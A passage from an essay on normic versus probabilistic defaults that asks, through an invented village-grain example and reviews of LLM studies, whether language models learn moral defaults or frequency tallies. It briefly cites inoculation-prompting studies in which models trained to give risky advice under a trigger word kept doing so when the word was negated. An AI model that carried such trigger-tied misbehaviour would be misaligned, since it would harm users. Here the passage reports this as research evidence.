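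The screen is very probably blue but not normally blue in Smith's sense. Tim's journey home from work is meant to be the reverse case. He would always be home by six if long-running roadworks didn't delay him day after day. Smith thinks there is a sense in which Tim is still normally home by six, even if he is late on most days. Each late arrival has an independent cause, and the best way to explain his arrival times is to treat six o'clock as the default and explain the departures from it. His punctuality is therefore a minority default, which applies when nothing else is known even though most actual cases depart from it.

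Tim's case is less convincing than the screen. It is more natural to say that Tim *would* normally be home by six, and "would" may just refer to what would happen without the roadworks. After ten years of roadworks, "Tim is normally home by six" sounds false and would mislead a visitor who relied on it. The example shows that the explanation of Tim's arrival times can have a default that most of them depart from, but not that people should keep expecting the default outcome once they know how rare it has become.

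The best reply to Tsu's puzzle about the Atlanteans and their matches was that we can find out what someone treats as normal by watching what they investigate. Another of Smith's cases makes this harder. Sue buys one ticket each year in a lottery with 100 tickets. Her chance of winning fifty years in a row is 1 in 10^100, the same as her chance of winning a single lottery with 10^100 tickets. Many people think they can know that Sue will not win fifty times, but not that she will lose the giant lottery. If she did win fifty times, they would suspect that the draw was rigged and investigate. Smith attributes this to a general reluctance to accept that a recognizable pattern could arise by chance. In a real lottery, the suspicion would also be reasonable, because fraud is far more likely than 1 in 10^100. People can therefore ask for an explanation because an event was improbable, not only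 because it departed from a default.

### What happens when claims are combined

Normic support and probability behave differently when someone combines several claims into one. Suppose E normically supports P and also normically supports Q. Then P and Q are both true in all the most normal worlds in which E is true, so E normically supports "P and Q". The same argument works for any number of claims, and for anything that follows logically from them.

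A conjunction has exactly as much normic support as its weakest part. We can measure the normic support for a claim by how abnormal things must become before the claim is false. If P first fails at the third level of abnormality and Q at the fifth, "P and Q" first fails at the third.

The more uncertain claims we combine, the less likely it is that all of them are true. Suppose ten people each told a lie, and each lie has an independent 0.95 probability of being wrong. The probability that all ten lies were wrong is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. With fourteen people, it falls below one half. Someone who accepts a claim exactly when its probability is above 0.9 would therefore accept, of each of the ten lies, that it was wrong, but would not accept that all ten were.

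A claim can have normic support even when it is almost certainly false. In Smith's example, a host invites fifty people to dinner, and all of them accept. Each has a 90 percent chance of coming. If the chances are independent, the probability that all fifty will come is about 1 in 200. But any guest who didn't come would have some explanation, such as a cold or a car accident, so the host's evidence normically supports the claim that everyone will be there.

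Smith considers two ways to respond. The first requires high probability as well as normic support, so the host may believe of each guest that he or she will come, but not that all fifty will. The second drops the probability requirement and lets the host believe that all fifty will come. Smith takes the second option seriously because it would be very strange to go down the guest list agreeing that each person will come and then refuse to agree that everyone will.

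Whichever response is right, a default is a poor guide when a decision depends on how many exceptions there are. The host should buy food for about 45 people, and an employer who dismisses all ten liars in the earlier example has a 40 percent chance of dismissing at least one person who did nothing wrong.

### System P and its two interpretations

Computer scientists have built formal systems for reasoning with defaults since around 1980. They disagree about what a default means, but there is some consensus on a core set of rules, called System P, for when one default follows from others. Friedman and Halpern's *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning* lists its six rules, and the table applies them to lying.

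| Rule | What one may infer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | Cases of a kind are normally of that kind | Lies are normally lies |
| Left logical equivalence | Logically equivalent descriptions have the same normal consequences | If lies to Ann and Bo are normally wrong, so are lies to Bo and Ann |
| Right weakening | Whatever logically follows from a normal consequence is also a normal consequence | If lies are normally wrong and hurtful, they are normally wrong |
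| And | Two normal consequences normally occur together | If lies are normally wrong and normally damage trust, they normally do both |
| Or | A consequence that is normal for each of two kinds is normal for cases of either kind | If lies to friends and lies to colleagues are normally wrong, so are lies to anyone who is a friend or a colleague |
| Cautious monotonicity | Learning that one normal consequence holds does not cancel another | If lies are normally wrong and normally damage trust, lies that damage trust are normally wrong |

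The rules are plausible, but not every formal system obeys them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on defeasible reasoning, an early system called default logic violates the "Or" rule because it does not allow reasoning by cases. It can contain the defaults that Quakers are normally pacifists and that the Amish normally are too, without yielding the conclusion that a man who is either Quaker or Amish is a pacifist.

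On one interpretation of System P, "if A, then normally B" means that B is true in all the most normal worlds in which A is true. This is Smith's definition of normic support, with A as the evidence. On the other, which goes back to the philosopher Ernest Adams, it means that B is extremely probable given A. In Adams's sense, a default follows from others if making their probabilities high enough brings its own probability as close to 1 as we like. Logicians have proved that each interpretation validates exactly the inferences that System P allows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl thought it remarkable that "two totally different interpretations of defaults yield identical sets of conclusions".

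The "And" rule is compatible with the probabilistic interpretation under Adams's test, which allows us to raise the probabilities of the premises. If ten independent claims each have a probability of 0.95, their conjunction has a probability of only 0.60, but raising each claim to 0.995 raises the conjunction to about 0.95. The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus its probability, and in a valid inference the uncertainty of the conclusion is never greater than the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. For ten claims at 0.95 that sum is 0.5, so the conjunction has a probability of at least 0.5 even if the claims are not independent.

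The rules fail if "normally" just means "in more than half of cases". A counterexample adapted from Friedman and Halpern involves ten lies. Four hurt someone and stay secret, four come to light and hurt nobody, and two hurt someone and come to light. Six hurt someone and six come to light, so on this reading lies normally hurt someone and normally come to light. The "And" rule then implies that lies normally do both, but only two of the ten do. Cautious monotonicity implies that lies that come to light normally hurt someone, but only two of those six do.

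Friedman and Halpern also explain why interpretations as different as Smith's and Adams's agree. Roughly, System P requires that if two possibilities each rank below a third, the possibility that one or the other holds also ranks below it. Normality rankings have this property because "a hallucination or a strange light" is only as normal as the more normal of the two. Extreme probabilities have it too, since two negligible chances add up to another negligible chance. Ordinary probabilities do not, since two possibilities at 0.3 each are together more probable than one at 0.4. Friedman and Halpern prove that almost any interpretation with the required property validates exactly System P, so they call the agreement "almost inevitable".

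Obeying all of these rules therefore doesn't show that a reasoner holds normic defaults. A person or language model that obeyed them might be ranking situations by how normal they are, or might be relying on frequencies very close to 100 percent. Breaking a rule is more informative, because a reasoner that accepts each of ten claims but rejects their conjunction is not following a normality ranking alone. It may be applying a fixed probability threshold.

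A stronger set of rules would not remove the ambiguity. System P is too weak to capture all of default reasoning because it has no rule for ignoring irrelevant information. We cannot use it to infer from "lies are normally wrong" that lies told on a Tuesday are normally wrong, and every real lie comes with such details. Logicians can add a rule called rational monotonicity, under which a default survives a new fact unless that fact normally does not hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this rule also fits both normality rankings and probabilities, provided the probabilities are infinitely close to 1.

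### Whether what is normal must also be common

Smith holds that normalcy cannot be reduced to frequency, and Lance and Little likewise deny that privileged conditions have to be common. Schurz disagrees. He holds that "As are normally Bs" implies that most As are Bs, though it gives no exact proportion, and he calls this the statistical consequence thesis. If the thesis is true, we can test a normic law by counting; otherwise, we have to check each exception for an interfering cause.

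Schurz's argument, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on ceteris paribus laws that he co-wrote, starts from evolution. An organism survives only while it stays within a certain range of states. A mammal, for example, has to keep its body temperature within a few degrees. Natural selection has given organisms mechanisms that compensate for disturbances. These mechanisms sometimes fail, which is why laws about living things have exceptions. But if they had failed most of the time, the organisms would have died out. So the organisms we find must be in their normal states in the great majority of cases. Schurz thinks the argument also covers cultural evolution, and thus laws such as "governments normally try to keep the economy of their country intact".

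Schurz and Smith understand normality differently. Smith compares normal conditions to an idealized model, which leaves out complications to reveal an underlying pattern. Schurz thinks this comparison suits physics but not biology. Physicists describe an ideal planet as a point with mass that moves under a single force. No such planet exists, but normal birds do. Selection produced the complexity that lets a bird fly, so leaving it out would not give us a more ideal bird. Normal conditions for lying could be rare or even absent if they resemble the ideal planet, but they must be common if they resemble the normal bird.

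The argument works best for states that an organism must be in nearly all the time, and is weaker for outcomes that only have to happen often enough. A species of fish can survive for millions of years even though nearly all its eggs die, so selection does not guarantee that most eggs become fish. The argument also establishes a majority only "for most cases and times" in a system's evolution, so a law could stay true through a period when most cases were exceptions. If Smith is right about Tim, the claim that Tim is normally punctual stays true in this way during the roadworks.

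The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn connects normality with what a rational person expects. He takes normal conditions to be those that mostly hold in the small region of space and time we live in. He ranks worlds by number, with the most normal at zero, worlds with exceptions at one, and worlds with exceptions to those exceptions at two. An honest conversation between friends might have rank zero, an ordinary lie in a game of Diplomacy rank one, and a false fire alarm during the game rank two. A theory can therefore allow exceptions to exceptions and still tie normality to frequency.

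In *Statistical and Non-Statistical Normality*, Strößner (2013) argues that any descriptive account of normality must imply a statistical majority. Lance and Little could accept this and still deny that most killings must be wrong, because "morally in order" is not a purely descriptive condition.

### Selection and moral norms

If Schurz's argument extended to morality, a default against lying would imply that most lies are wrong, so the default and the statistics would usually support the same verdict. The most promising way to extend it is through the practice of telling people things. If people found that most statements were lies, they would stop believing what they heard, and the practice would collapse. The practice has survived, so most statements are probably sincere.

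Trust requires most statements to be sincere, but "lies are normally wrong" is a claim about lies. In a community where 97 of every 100 statements are sincere, the other three might be two bluffs in card games and one betrayal. People there can trust what they hear, so the practice of making statements survives, even though two-thirds of the lies are innocent. The need for trust therefore limits how many harmful lies people can tell without determining what share of lies are harmful.

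Perhaps selection acts on the moral rule itself. Groups that teach "lying is wrong" might do better than groups that don't, even if the rule is wrong about most lies, because a rule's value also depends on how serious the mistakes it prevents and causes are. Suppose letting a harmful lie pass does 100 times as much harm as objecting to a harmless one. Then objecting to every unmarked lie does less harm than objecting to none, as long as more than 1 in 101 of them is harmful. Selection could therefore produce a minority default about lying, much as people install smoke alarms that go off mostly for burnt toast.

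The survival of a rule also does not show that it is correct. Rules that demanded revenge for an insult lasted for centuries in many places, and people who followed them may have thought that an insult normally called for a duel. Selection explains, at most, which norms people accept. This still matters for a language model because it learns from what people write. If a group has to condemn most of the lies it discusses to maintain its norm against lying, the most frequent judgment of lies in its writing will usually match the default. But a group could also maintain the norm by teaching it to children as a general rule, while telling stories that are mostly about clever deceptions.

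*Folk Judgments of Normality* reports three experiments which suggest that both the average and the ideal influence what people consider normal. The same mixture helped explain how people use adjectives that come in degrees, such as "large". These results suggest that the people whose writing trains a model may not separate normality from frequency, so a model that learned their defaults accurately could have defaults that shift somewhat with frequency. The results do not refute Smith, who asks what justifies a belief, or Schurz, whose thesis is about scientific laws.

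## What each explanation predicts about a trained model

A group can teach that a rule holds in general while most of the cases it writes about are exceptions. Suppose a village bans taking grain from the common store without asking the keeper, who has to know how much is left in order to share it fairly. When the river floods, nobody can reach the keeper's house, so people take what they need without asking.

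The village has recorded 1,000 verdicts on people who took grain without asking. The verdict is "wrong" in 297 of the 300 cases from ordinary days, but in only 14 of the 700 cases from floods. Overall, 311 verdicts, or 31.1 percent, are "wrong".

### Three learners

Three hypothetical programs learn from these records. The *overall tally* ignores the circumstances and outputs whichever verdict is more common across all the records. Since "wrong" makes up less than half of them, it never outputs "wrong", even for a villager who takes grain without asking on a dry morning while the keeper is next door. The *contextual tally* uses the frequency of each verdict in the given circumstances, which for "wrong" is 99 percent on ordinary days and 2 percent during floods. The *default learner* uses the generalization that taking grain without asking is normally wrong, and treats a flood as a defeater.

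Training would soon eliminate the overall tally. It always assigns "wrong" a probability of 31.1 percent, so its average loss under the logarithmic penalty used in training is 0.62, compared with 0.085 for the contextual tally. But the default learner can also reach 0.085, by assigning "wrong" a probability of 99 percent when there is no defeater and 2 percent when there is a flood. As long as every case states the weather, the default learner and the contextual tally give the same verdicts with the same confidence, and even a million more such cases would not distinguish them.

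Much of the testing of real models has this limitation. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a rule such as "do not kill". In the basic version, 19 of the 22 mostly kept to the rule. Sauter and Schirmer then spelled out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, described the suffering vividly, or turned a stranger into a relative. Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. So the models respond to context, but a contextual tally would too.

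The few verdicts that go against the trend are more interesting. In the contextual tally, the three acquittals on ordinary days and the 14 condemnations during floods are only the remaining 1 and 2 percent. Someone with a default would ask what was special about the three acquittals, and someone who knew why floods excuse people would ask the same about the 14 condemnations. Perhaps the keeper was inside the store during those floods and the takers could easily have asked permission. If the records mention this, though, a contextual tally with finer categories will capture it too.

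### The unmarked case and what writers leave out

Suppose a question about whether Mara was wrong to take grain from the store without asking doesn't mention the weather. The default learner outputs "wrong" because the question doesn't indicate a defeater. This is a minority default. Other examples are Tim's punctuality during the roadworks and a plural ending that speakers give to new words although most existing nouns take a different one. The contextual tally has to estimate the weather. If it assumes a 70 percent chance of a flood, as in the records, it gives "wrong" a probability of 31.1 percent and so outputs "not wrong".

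People don't mention ordinary and unusual circumstances equally often, so this isn't a clean test. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) use "reporting bias" for the gap between how common something is and how often people write about it. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 0.7 million times, while "was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time". This is partly because, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, speakers try to say as much as their hearers need and no more, so they don't usually mention that an acquaintance has two legs.

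Floods may dominate the village's records because of reporting bias. If the river floods three days a year and people write mostly about those days, the default holds on most days but appears in a minority of the records. Frequency tracking concerns the training text, so a tally's output would still depend on the count in the records.

Reporting bias also affects what each record mentions. Suppose writers mention the flood in 95 percent of the flood records, but note in only 10 percent of the others that the day was ordinary. Then 305 records leave out the weather, 270 about ordinary days and 35 about floods. About 268 of the 305 verdicts, or 88 percent, are "wrong". The contextual tally now gives "wrong" for Mara too, because a record that leaves out the weather is probably about an ordinary day. Her verdict would change only if writers left the flood out of more than about 39 percent of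 the flood records.

A researcher who controls the training text can remove this evidence by deleting the weather from half the records of each kind. Of the 500 records that then don't mention the weather, 350 concern floods, and the figure for "wrong" returns to 31.1 percent. But a language model has already been trained on much other text, in which conditions that went unmentioned were usually normal, and it could apply that pattern to the village. The cleanest test would therefore use a network trained from scratch.

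Models can learn some of what writers leave out. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked large language models for the typical colors of objects. Text is a poor guide to these colors because, for example, "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana". Earlier studies had found that small models exaggerate such distortions, but the very large models overcame some of them. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, however, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) found that more data and larger models did not fill similar gaps in models trained on captioned images. People writing captions seldom count objects, say which object is to the left of another, or mention what is absent. Training on captions from annotators told to include these facts did help. So it may matter whether the training text states the normal condition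 anywhere.

Descriptions of exceptions can reveal the default. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A villager might write that Mara took grain without asking, *but* nobody minded, because the river was up. A tally of verdicts counts this as one more "not wrong", while a network that has learned how people use "but" could infer that somebody would normally have minded. The network might learn the default better from 700 flood records written this way than from the 300 ordinary ones.

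### What an ideal learner would infer

Perhaps a good enough statistical learner would arrive at a default anyway. The philosopher Shaun Nichols has argued that people learn moral rules by rational inference from a few examples. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) argues that people rely on the "size principle", which also helps explain how children learn words. When two hypotheses fit the evidence and one is nested inside the other, the smaller one is more probable, other things being equal.

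May's (2023) *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* illustrates this with dice. A friend picks one of several dice with six to ten sides, rolls it 12 times, and gets only numbers below six. Any of the dice could have produced this result. But each number has a probability of 1/6 with the six-sided die and 1/10 with the ten-sided one, so the 12 rolls are (10/6)^12, or about 460, times as likely with the six-sided die.

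Rules can be nested too. The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which people saw sample violations where someone's action caused an outcome. They extended the rule to similar actions, but not to cases where someone failed to prevent the outcome. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) varied the size of the smaller hypothesis, that a rule applies to only one group. In the study, 480 adults saw an island with two invented groups and were shown four members of one group breaking a rule, for example by wearing a ribbon. The share of answers that applied the rule to both groups was 28 percent when the rule-breakers' group made up 20 percent of the islanders, and 48 percent when it made up 80 percent. The size principle predicts an increase, although participants extended the rule more readily than an unbiased calculation predicts.

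Suppose a newcomer to the village hears of four people who did wrong by taking grain, all on ordinary days. If 30 percent of takings happen on ordinary days, and the four are a random sample of the violations, the evidence favors "wrong on ordinary days" over "always wrong" by (1/0.3)^4, or about 123 to 1. The newcomer has therefore learned that the rule doesn't apply during floods, without hearing about anyone who took grain during one.

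However, a narrow rule is not yet a default, because the newcomer can't use it to judge the unmarked case until somebody mentions the weather. The "neither" enabler in McKeever and Ridge's example of pain also leaves the unmarked case undecided.

People who learn a set of rules may settle unmentioned cases by assuming that whatever the rules don't prohibit is permitted, or that whatever they don't permit is prohibited. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) reports two studies of these assumptions in adults and in children aged four to six. The framing of the rules affected what people inferred about new cases, though the youngest children were restrictive even after learning only prohibitions. If the village teaches "you may take grain during a flood", a learner can reasonably assume that taking it at other times is forbidden. If it teaches "don't take grain on ordinary days", the same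 learner may assume that anything else is fine. A researcher could therefore try to reverse a model's default by rewording the rules while keeping every count the same.

Learners who only watch what people do have a harder task. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built simulated agents that live by picking apples beside a river. A new agent watches three experienced ones and uses regularities in their behavior to estimate which of 68 possible rules they share. It assumes that everyone follows a shared rule at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time, where ε is the maximum rate of violations.

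With five real norms in force, the new agent found 83 percent of them within 300 steps, but only about a third of the rules it accepted were norms that the others followed. Some of its mistakes were logical variants of real norms, and others were regularities that nobody intended. For example, the experienced agents kept the river clean, so nobody moved about while it was more than 55 percent dirty, and the new agent concluded that moving about then was forbidden. It also tended to miss the real obligation to pay the agent who cleans the river, because the payer often failed to catch up with the cleaner. A language model has an advantage over this agent because people write down their judgments about behavior as well as the behavior itself.

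### Excuses the records do not contain

Suppose that Mara took the grain on a dry day when the keeper was in quarantine and nobody could speak to him. No record mentions a quarantine. A contextual tally that sorts cases by weather outputs "wrong" with 99 percent confidence. A default learner outputs "not wrong" if it has also learned that floods are an exception because nobody can ask the keeper. If it has only memorized that floods are an exception, it outputs "wrong" too. The case therefore tests for the default together with an understanding of why exceptions to it hold. People seem to have this understanding. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) notes that they can judge moral exceptions in cases they have never been in or heard about.

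A statistical learner could pass the test by sorting cases according to whether anyone could have asked the keeper. It could also rely on experience with other rules. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017), Ayars and Nichols suggest that learners form an "overhypothesis", an expectation about rules in general drawn from the rules they already know. A model that has read about thousands of duties that lapse when nobody can perform them would excuse Mara without needing a default about grain.

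Reversing the case makes imitation a little harder. During a flood, the keeper is in the store stacking sandbags, and Mara takes grain without a word to him. Most flood records say "not wrong", but the reason for the exception doesn't apply here. The simplest variant is to state that the river did *not* flood that day. A learner that has attached the exception to the word "flood" will still excuse Mara.

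Real networks sometimes make this mistake. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers trained models to give risky advice under instructions that contained an invented word for a kind of quarantine. The bad behavior often returned even when the instructions negated that word, although the effect varied widely in size between training runs. Models may find negation hard partly because people rarely write about what is absent or did not happen. A villager, for example, has little reason to write that there was no flood. Kamath and colleagues estimated that only about 0.1 percent of the captions in one large collection really describe something absent.

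### Details that should not matter

If a comet was visible on the dry day when Mara took the grain, her act is still wrong. A default learner should output that verdict, though it needs more than System P to do so. The contextual tally's output depends on which records it treats as similar. Villagers probably write down strange details mostly at strange times, so most records with an odd detail will be flood records. If the tally had picked up this pattern, the comet would lead it to output that Mara's act was not wrong. A tally trained on enough records involving other rules would reflect that comets make no difference to the share of "wrong" verdicts, and its output would match the default learner's.

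In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories with no moral bearing, such as one about a foul smell, before moral questions. In dilemmas where one action was clearly right, the unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, over 30 percent less likely on average to follow the moral rule. The stories had no significant effect on how GPT-4.1, a much larger model, judged other people's conduct.

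With the small model, pleasant and neutral stories also reduced rule-following. The model may treat any added detail as an excuse, or the extra text may confuse such a small model and push its choice between two options toward chance. Adding the same stories to flood cases would help distinguish the two. If the model treats details as excuses, "not wrong" should stay as likely as before or become more likely, whereas confusion should make "wrong" more likely.

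### A later run of exceptions

Next, suppose a very wet year adds 9,000 verdicts to the village's records, all about floods and 2 percent of them "wrong". If these records mention the flood, the contextual tally for silent cases doesn't change. If none of them mentions it, they join the 305 earlier silent records, and the share of "wrong" among silent records falls from 88 to about 5 percent. The contextual tally then gives "not wrong" for Mara in the unmarked case, while the default learner still gives "wrong", provided that its default survives the new training.

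That proviso weakens the test, because a model that changes its verdict may have had a default and lost it. Measuring how much text the change takes is more informative. A tally that gives all records equal weight would switch after about 240 silent flood records. If a network kept its verdict through thousands of them, while learning other facts from the new text at the usual speed, that would be evidence of something other than counting.

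Even then, the network may have learned to distinguish the old records from the new ones. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions, half in Spanish and half in French. On new questions, the model answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time. In another run, the researchers put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each Spanish example but not the French ones. When tested without the instruction, the resulting model answered in French and never in Spanish. The Spanish examples had no visible effect on its answers without the instruction, because the instruction had accounted for the Spanish during training.

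Any consistent difference could serve as such a label, including a date or a new clerk's phrasing. A network that used it would seem to have a very stable default about unmarked cases, although it had only learned to tie the new verdicts to the label. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests a way to check. In two sizes of one model family, prompts brought the suppressed behavior back more strongly when they produced internal states similar to those from the labeled training examples. In the village example, one could test this by repeating the question about Mara in the new clerk's style and seeing whether the verdict changes.

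An easier version of the test puts the exceptions into a single conversation. *AMEL* (2026) reports that a run of one-sided messages significantly shifted later judgments in ten of 12 models, toward the messages' side in nine of them. The shifts were small, about 0.17 standard deviations for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. One would expect this if recent frequencies affect a model's judgments, but it is not strong evidence against defaults, because a person who reasons from defaults might also start to wonder whether the river was up after hearing 20 villagers in a row excused for taking grain.

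### Explanation and amends

For the default learner, only "not wrong" verdicts need an explanation, and the flood provides it. The contextual tally treats both kinds of weather the same way, since a flood lowers the probability of "wrong" to 2 percent and a dry day raises it to 99 percent. A learner that explained whichever verdict is less common would do the reverse of the default learner. Only 31.1 percent of the verdicts are "wrong", so it would explain those by the dry weather and leave the "not wrong" verdicts unexplained.

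However, human writing already contains the asymmetry. People explain why something was all right despite appearances, and a model that predicts their sentences will do the same. To rule out this imitation, a researcher would have to train a network only on records that contain just the circumstances and the verdict, and then check which verdicts it treats as needing a reason. Such a network could not state reasons in words, so the researcher would have to measure something else, such as which missing facts it requests before giving a verdict.

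Amends raise a similar problem. After the flood, Mara should tell the keeper how much grain she took. The flood cancelled her duty to ask because she could not do so, but the keeper still needs to know how much is left. The record "flood, not wrong" does not distinguish her act from eating her own grain, which she would not have to report. A model that understood the ban would distinguish them, but so would a model trained on enough stories about emergencies, as with apologies for justified lies. A better test is a flood that also washed away the whole store. A report would then be pointless, and a model that still recommended one would probably be following the stories.

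The table gives each learner's prediction in its simplest form, before any of the imitations described above.

| Test | Overall tally | Contextual tally | Default learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, stated | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Flood, stated | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Weather unstated, and silence is no clue to it | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Dry day, keeper in quarantine | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong, if it has learned why floods excuse |
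| Dry day with a comet | Not wrong | Depends on which records it treats as similar | Wrong |
| Weather unstated, after 9,000 silent flood records | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong, if the default survives |
| Verdict that needs explaining | "Wrong", if either | Both equally | "Not wrong" |
| Report owed after a flood | No prediction | No prediction | Yes, if it has learned what the ban is for |

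## Tests of default reasoning with generic sentences

Researchers have tested whether models can reason with a default stated in the prompt. For example, a prompt might state that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, then ask whether Tweety flies. These tests mostly concern animals, objects and invented creatures, not morality. They show whether a model can use a default it is given, but not whether it learned one in training. Still, a model that can't withdraw "Tweety flies" on learning that Tweety is a penguin is unlikely to do better with moral exceptions, such as lying in a card game.

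### Twenty patterns of inference

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of inference taken from benchmark problems in logic and computer science. In the "Penguin Principle", birds fly, penguins don't, all penguins are birds, and Tweety is a penguin. One may infer that Tweety doesn't fly, because the default about the narrower kind overrides the one about the wider kind. In the "Nixon Diamond", Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both. The two defaults conflict, so one may not infer that Nixon is a pacifist. In "Basic Default Reasoning", heavy blocks are on the table, blocks A and B are heavy, and A is not on the table. One may still infer that B is on the table.

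Kirkpatrick and Sterken wrote one instance of each pattern themselves and used a language model to help produce 19 more, which they checked by hand. They also made 20 matched instances with nonsense words, such as "zarpies live in the ocean" and "Sue is a zarpie". The models could answer only "yes" or "no". The correct answers come from experts in the literature. Ordinary people sometimes disagree with these experts; for example, they often hesitate to apply one default to an individual that they know violates another.

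On 15 patterns that Kirkpatrick and Sterken consider uncontroversial, Claude 3 Opus got 96.5 percent right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0 percent. Random guessing would score 50 percent, but always answering "yes" would score about 80 percent, because "yes" is correct for 12 of the 15 patterns. Four of the 28 models scored between 78 and 80 percent. The top scores are more impressive, because a model can't reach 96 percent without also getting most of the "no" questions right.

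The frequency of "yes" answers on the ordinary instances correlated with the frequency on the nonsense ones at 0.95 on average, although random samples of the items gave only about 0.72. Kirkpatrick and Sterken conclude that the models respond to logical structure and not to associations between words. The accuracy scores are better evidence for this than the correlation, which could arise simply because some models output "yes" more readily than others, whatever the words. Since the accuracy scores cover both versions, the two best models must have done nearly as well on the nonsense instances as on the ordinary ones.

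Small changes in form affected the models' answers more than they should have. Several rewordings of the question about blocks made almost no difference, but answers to another rewording did not correlate with answers to the standard wording. Reversing the order of two premises raised one small model's score on another reasoning pattern from 0 to about 80 percent.

When the models had to explain their reasoning step by step before answering, the 18 that had scored above 75 percent lost 11 points on average. This average is a poor guide to individual models, because two Llama 2 models and Yi Chat 34B lost between 33 and 42 points each, more than half of the total loss, while four models improved.

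Kirkpatrick and Sterken examined the wrong answers of three models. Sometimes a model treated a generic as a universal claim, applied the standards of deduction, or reached a conclusion that didn't fit its own steps. They call a fourth kind of error "overly statistical", where the model relied on frequency when it should have accepted the default. Such errors would be the most direct sign of frequency tracking in the study, but the paper doesn't report how many there were, and its example doesn't fit the label. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused to infer from "spiders spin webs" that brave spiders spin webs. It explained that the first sentence contains no information about bravery, and didn't mention how many spiders spin webs.

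### Deduction and the habit of answering "yes"

A default supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. To test whether models distinguish support from a guarantee, Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked them three versions of the same question for eight of the patterns. The table shows the simplest pattern, with the average accuracy of the 28 models.

| Premises and question | Correct answer | Average accuracy | Accuracy of a model that always outputs "yes" |
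|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute and Chuck is a cat. Can we defeasibly infer that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 80.5% | 100% |
| Cats are cute and Chuck is a cat. Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | No | 25.1% | 0% |
| *All* cats are cute and Chuck is a cat. Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 74.8% | 100% |

The models that did best on the defeasible version tended to do worst on the deductive version with the generic (correlation −0.68). They may treat defaults as strict rules, reading "cats are cute" as "all cats are cute". But a tendency to answer "yes" would also produce a negative correlation, because models with a stronger tendency would do better on the defeasible question and worse on the deductive one. Kirkpatrick and Sterken mention this possibility for three of the eight patterns. The averages do not help to choose between the explanations, because the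 models answered "yes" to the deductive question about 75 percent of the time whether or not the premise contained "all".

The models can't have an unconditional habit of answering "yes". In 87 percent of cases, they correctly refuse to infer that Tweety flies when the premises state that birds fly, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety does *not* fly. They may still answer "yes" unless a premise contradicts the conclusion. A question whose premises neither support nor contradict the conclusion would help distinguish this habit from reading the generic as universal. One example is whether Chuck is cute if cats are cute and Chuck is a dog. Of the two explanations, only the habit gives the models a reason to answer "yes".

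### Which patterns could separate normality from probability

Correct answers about nonsense words are good evidence against word association, because no training text mentions where Sue the zarpie lives and the model has to use the sentence in the prompt. However, a model could treat "zarpies live in the ocean" as "nearly all zarpies live in the ocean" and give the same answer. No pattern that follows from System P, such as the Penguin Principle, can distinguish normality from very high probability. For a penguin, a model that tracks frequencies would also rely on the low rate of flight among penguins instead of the high rate among birds.

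Patterns with a known exception come closest to testing for a default. In the question about heavy blocks, the only block whose position is given is not on the table, so counting the cases in the prompt would favor the wrong answer for block B. A default would still imply that B is on the table. The 28 models averaged only 59 percent on this pattern and about 61 percent on two variants, compared with 80.5 percent on the simplest inference. Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse than chance. In one explanation, Gemini 1.5 Flash treated a hummingbird that didn't drink nectar as a reason not to infer that another one did. These failures look more like counting cases than applying a default. But success would not establish a default, since someone who thinks that 95 percent of heavy blocks are on the table would also expect B to be there.

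Another pattern slightly favors frequency estimates over a bare normality ranking. Dogs are hairy and have four legs, but Fido, a dog, has three legs. The expected inference is that Fido is still hairy. A bare normality ranking may not support this inference, because a world with a three-legged Fido is already abnormal and the ranking need not determine what else is abnormal in it. A frequency estimate supports the inference as long as losing a leg is unrelated to hair. A set of separate defaults, each with its own defeaters, also supports it and is closer to what Lance and Little describe.

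None of the 20 patterns includes the frequency of exceptions, and none combines enough conclusions for their risks of error to add up, as they did in the example of the host with fifty dinner guests. Adding either feature would test the distinction more directly than adding models or instances.

### Dropping the generic itself

Some models from 2023 and early 2024 failed a simpler test. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) asked seven open-weight models whether generics such as "birds fly" were true. When a model agreed, they gave it an exception, such as that penguins don't fly, and asked again. Agreement fell significantly in all seven. When the generics were abstract, such as "birds have property P", four of the models never agreed the second time.

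By the paper's own standard, the models did not respond as people do. Its results section assumes that people still accept "birds fly" after hearing about penguins, and its introduction says that a classical reasoner would reject the generic. Yet its abstract describes this response as "in accordance with human nonmonotonic reasoning abilities".

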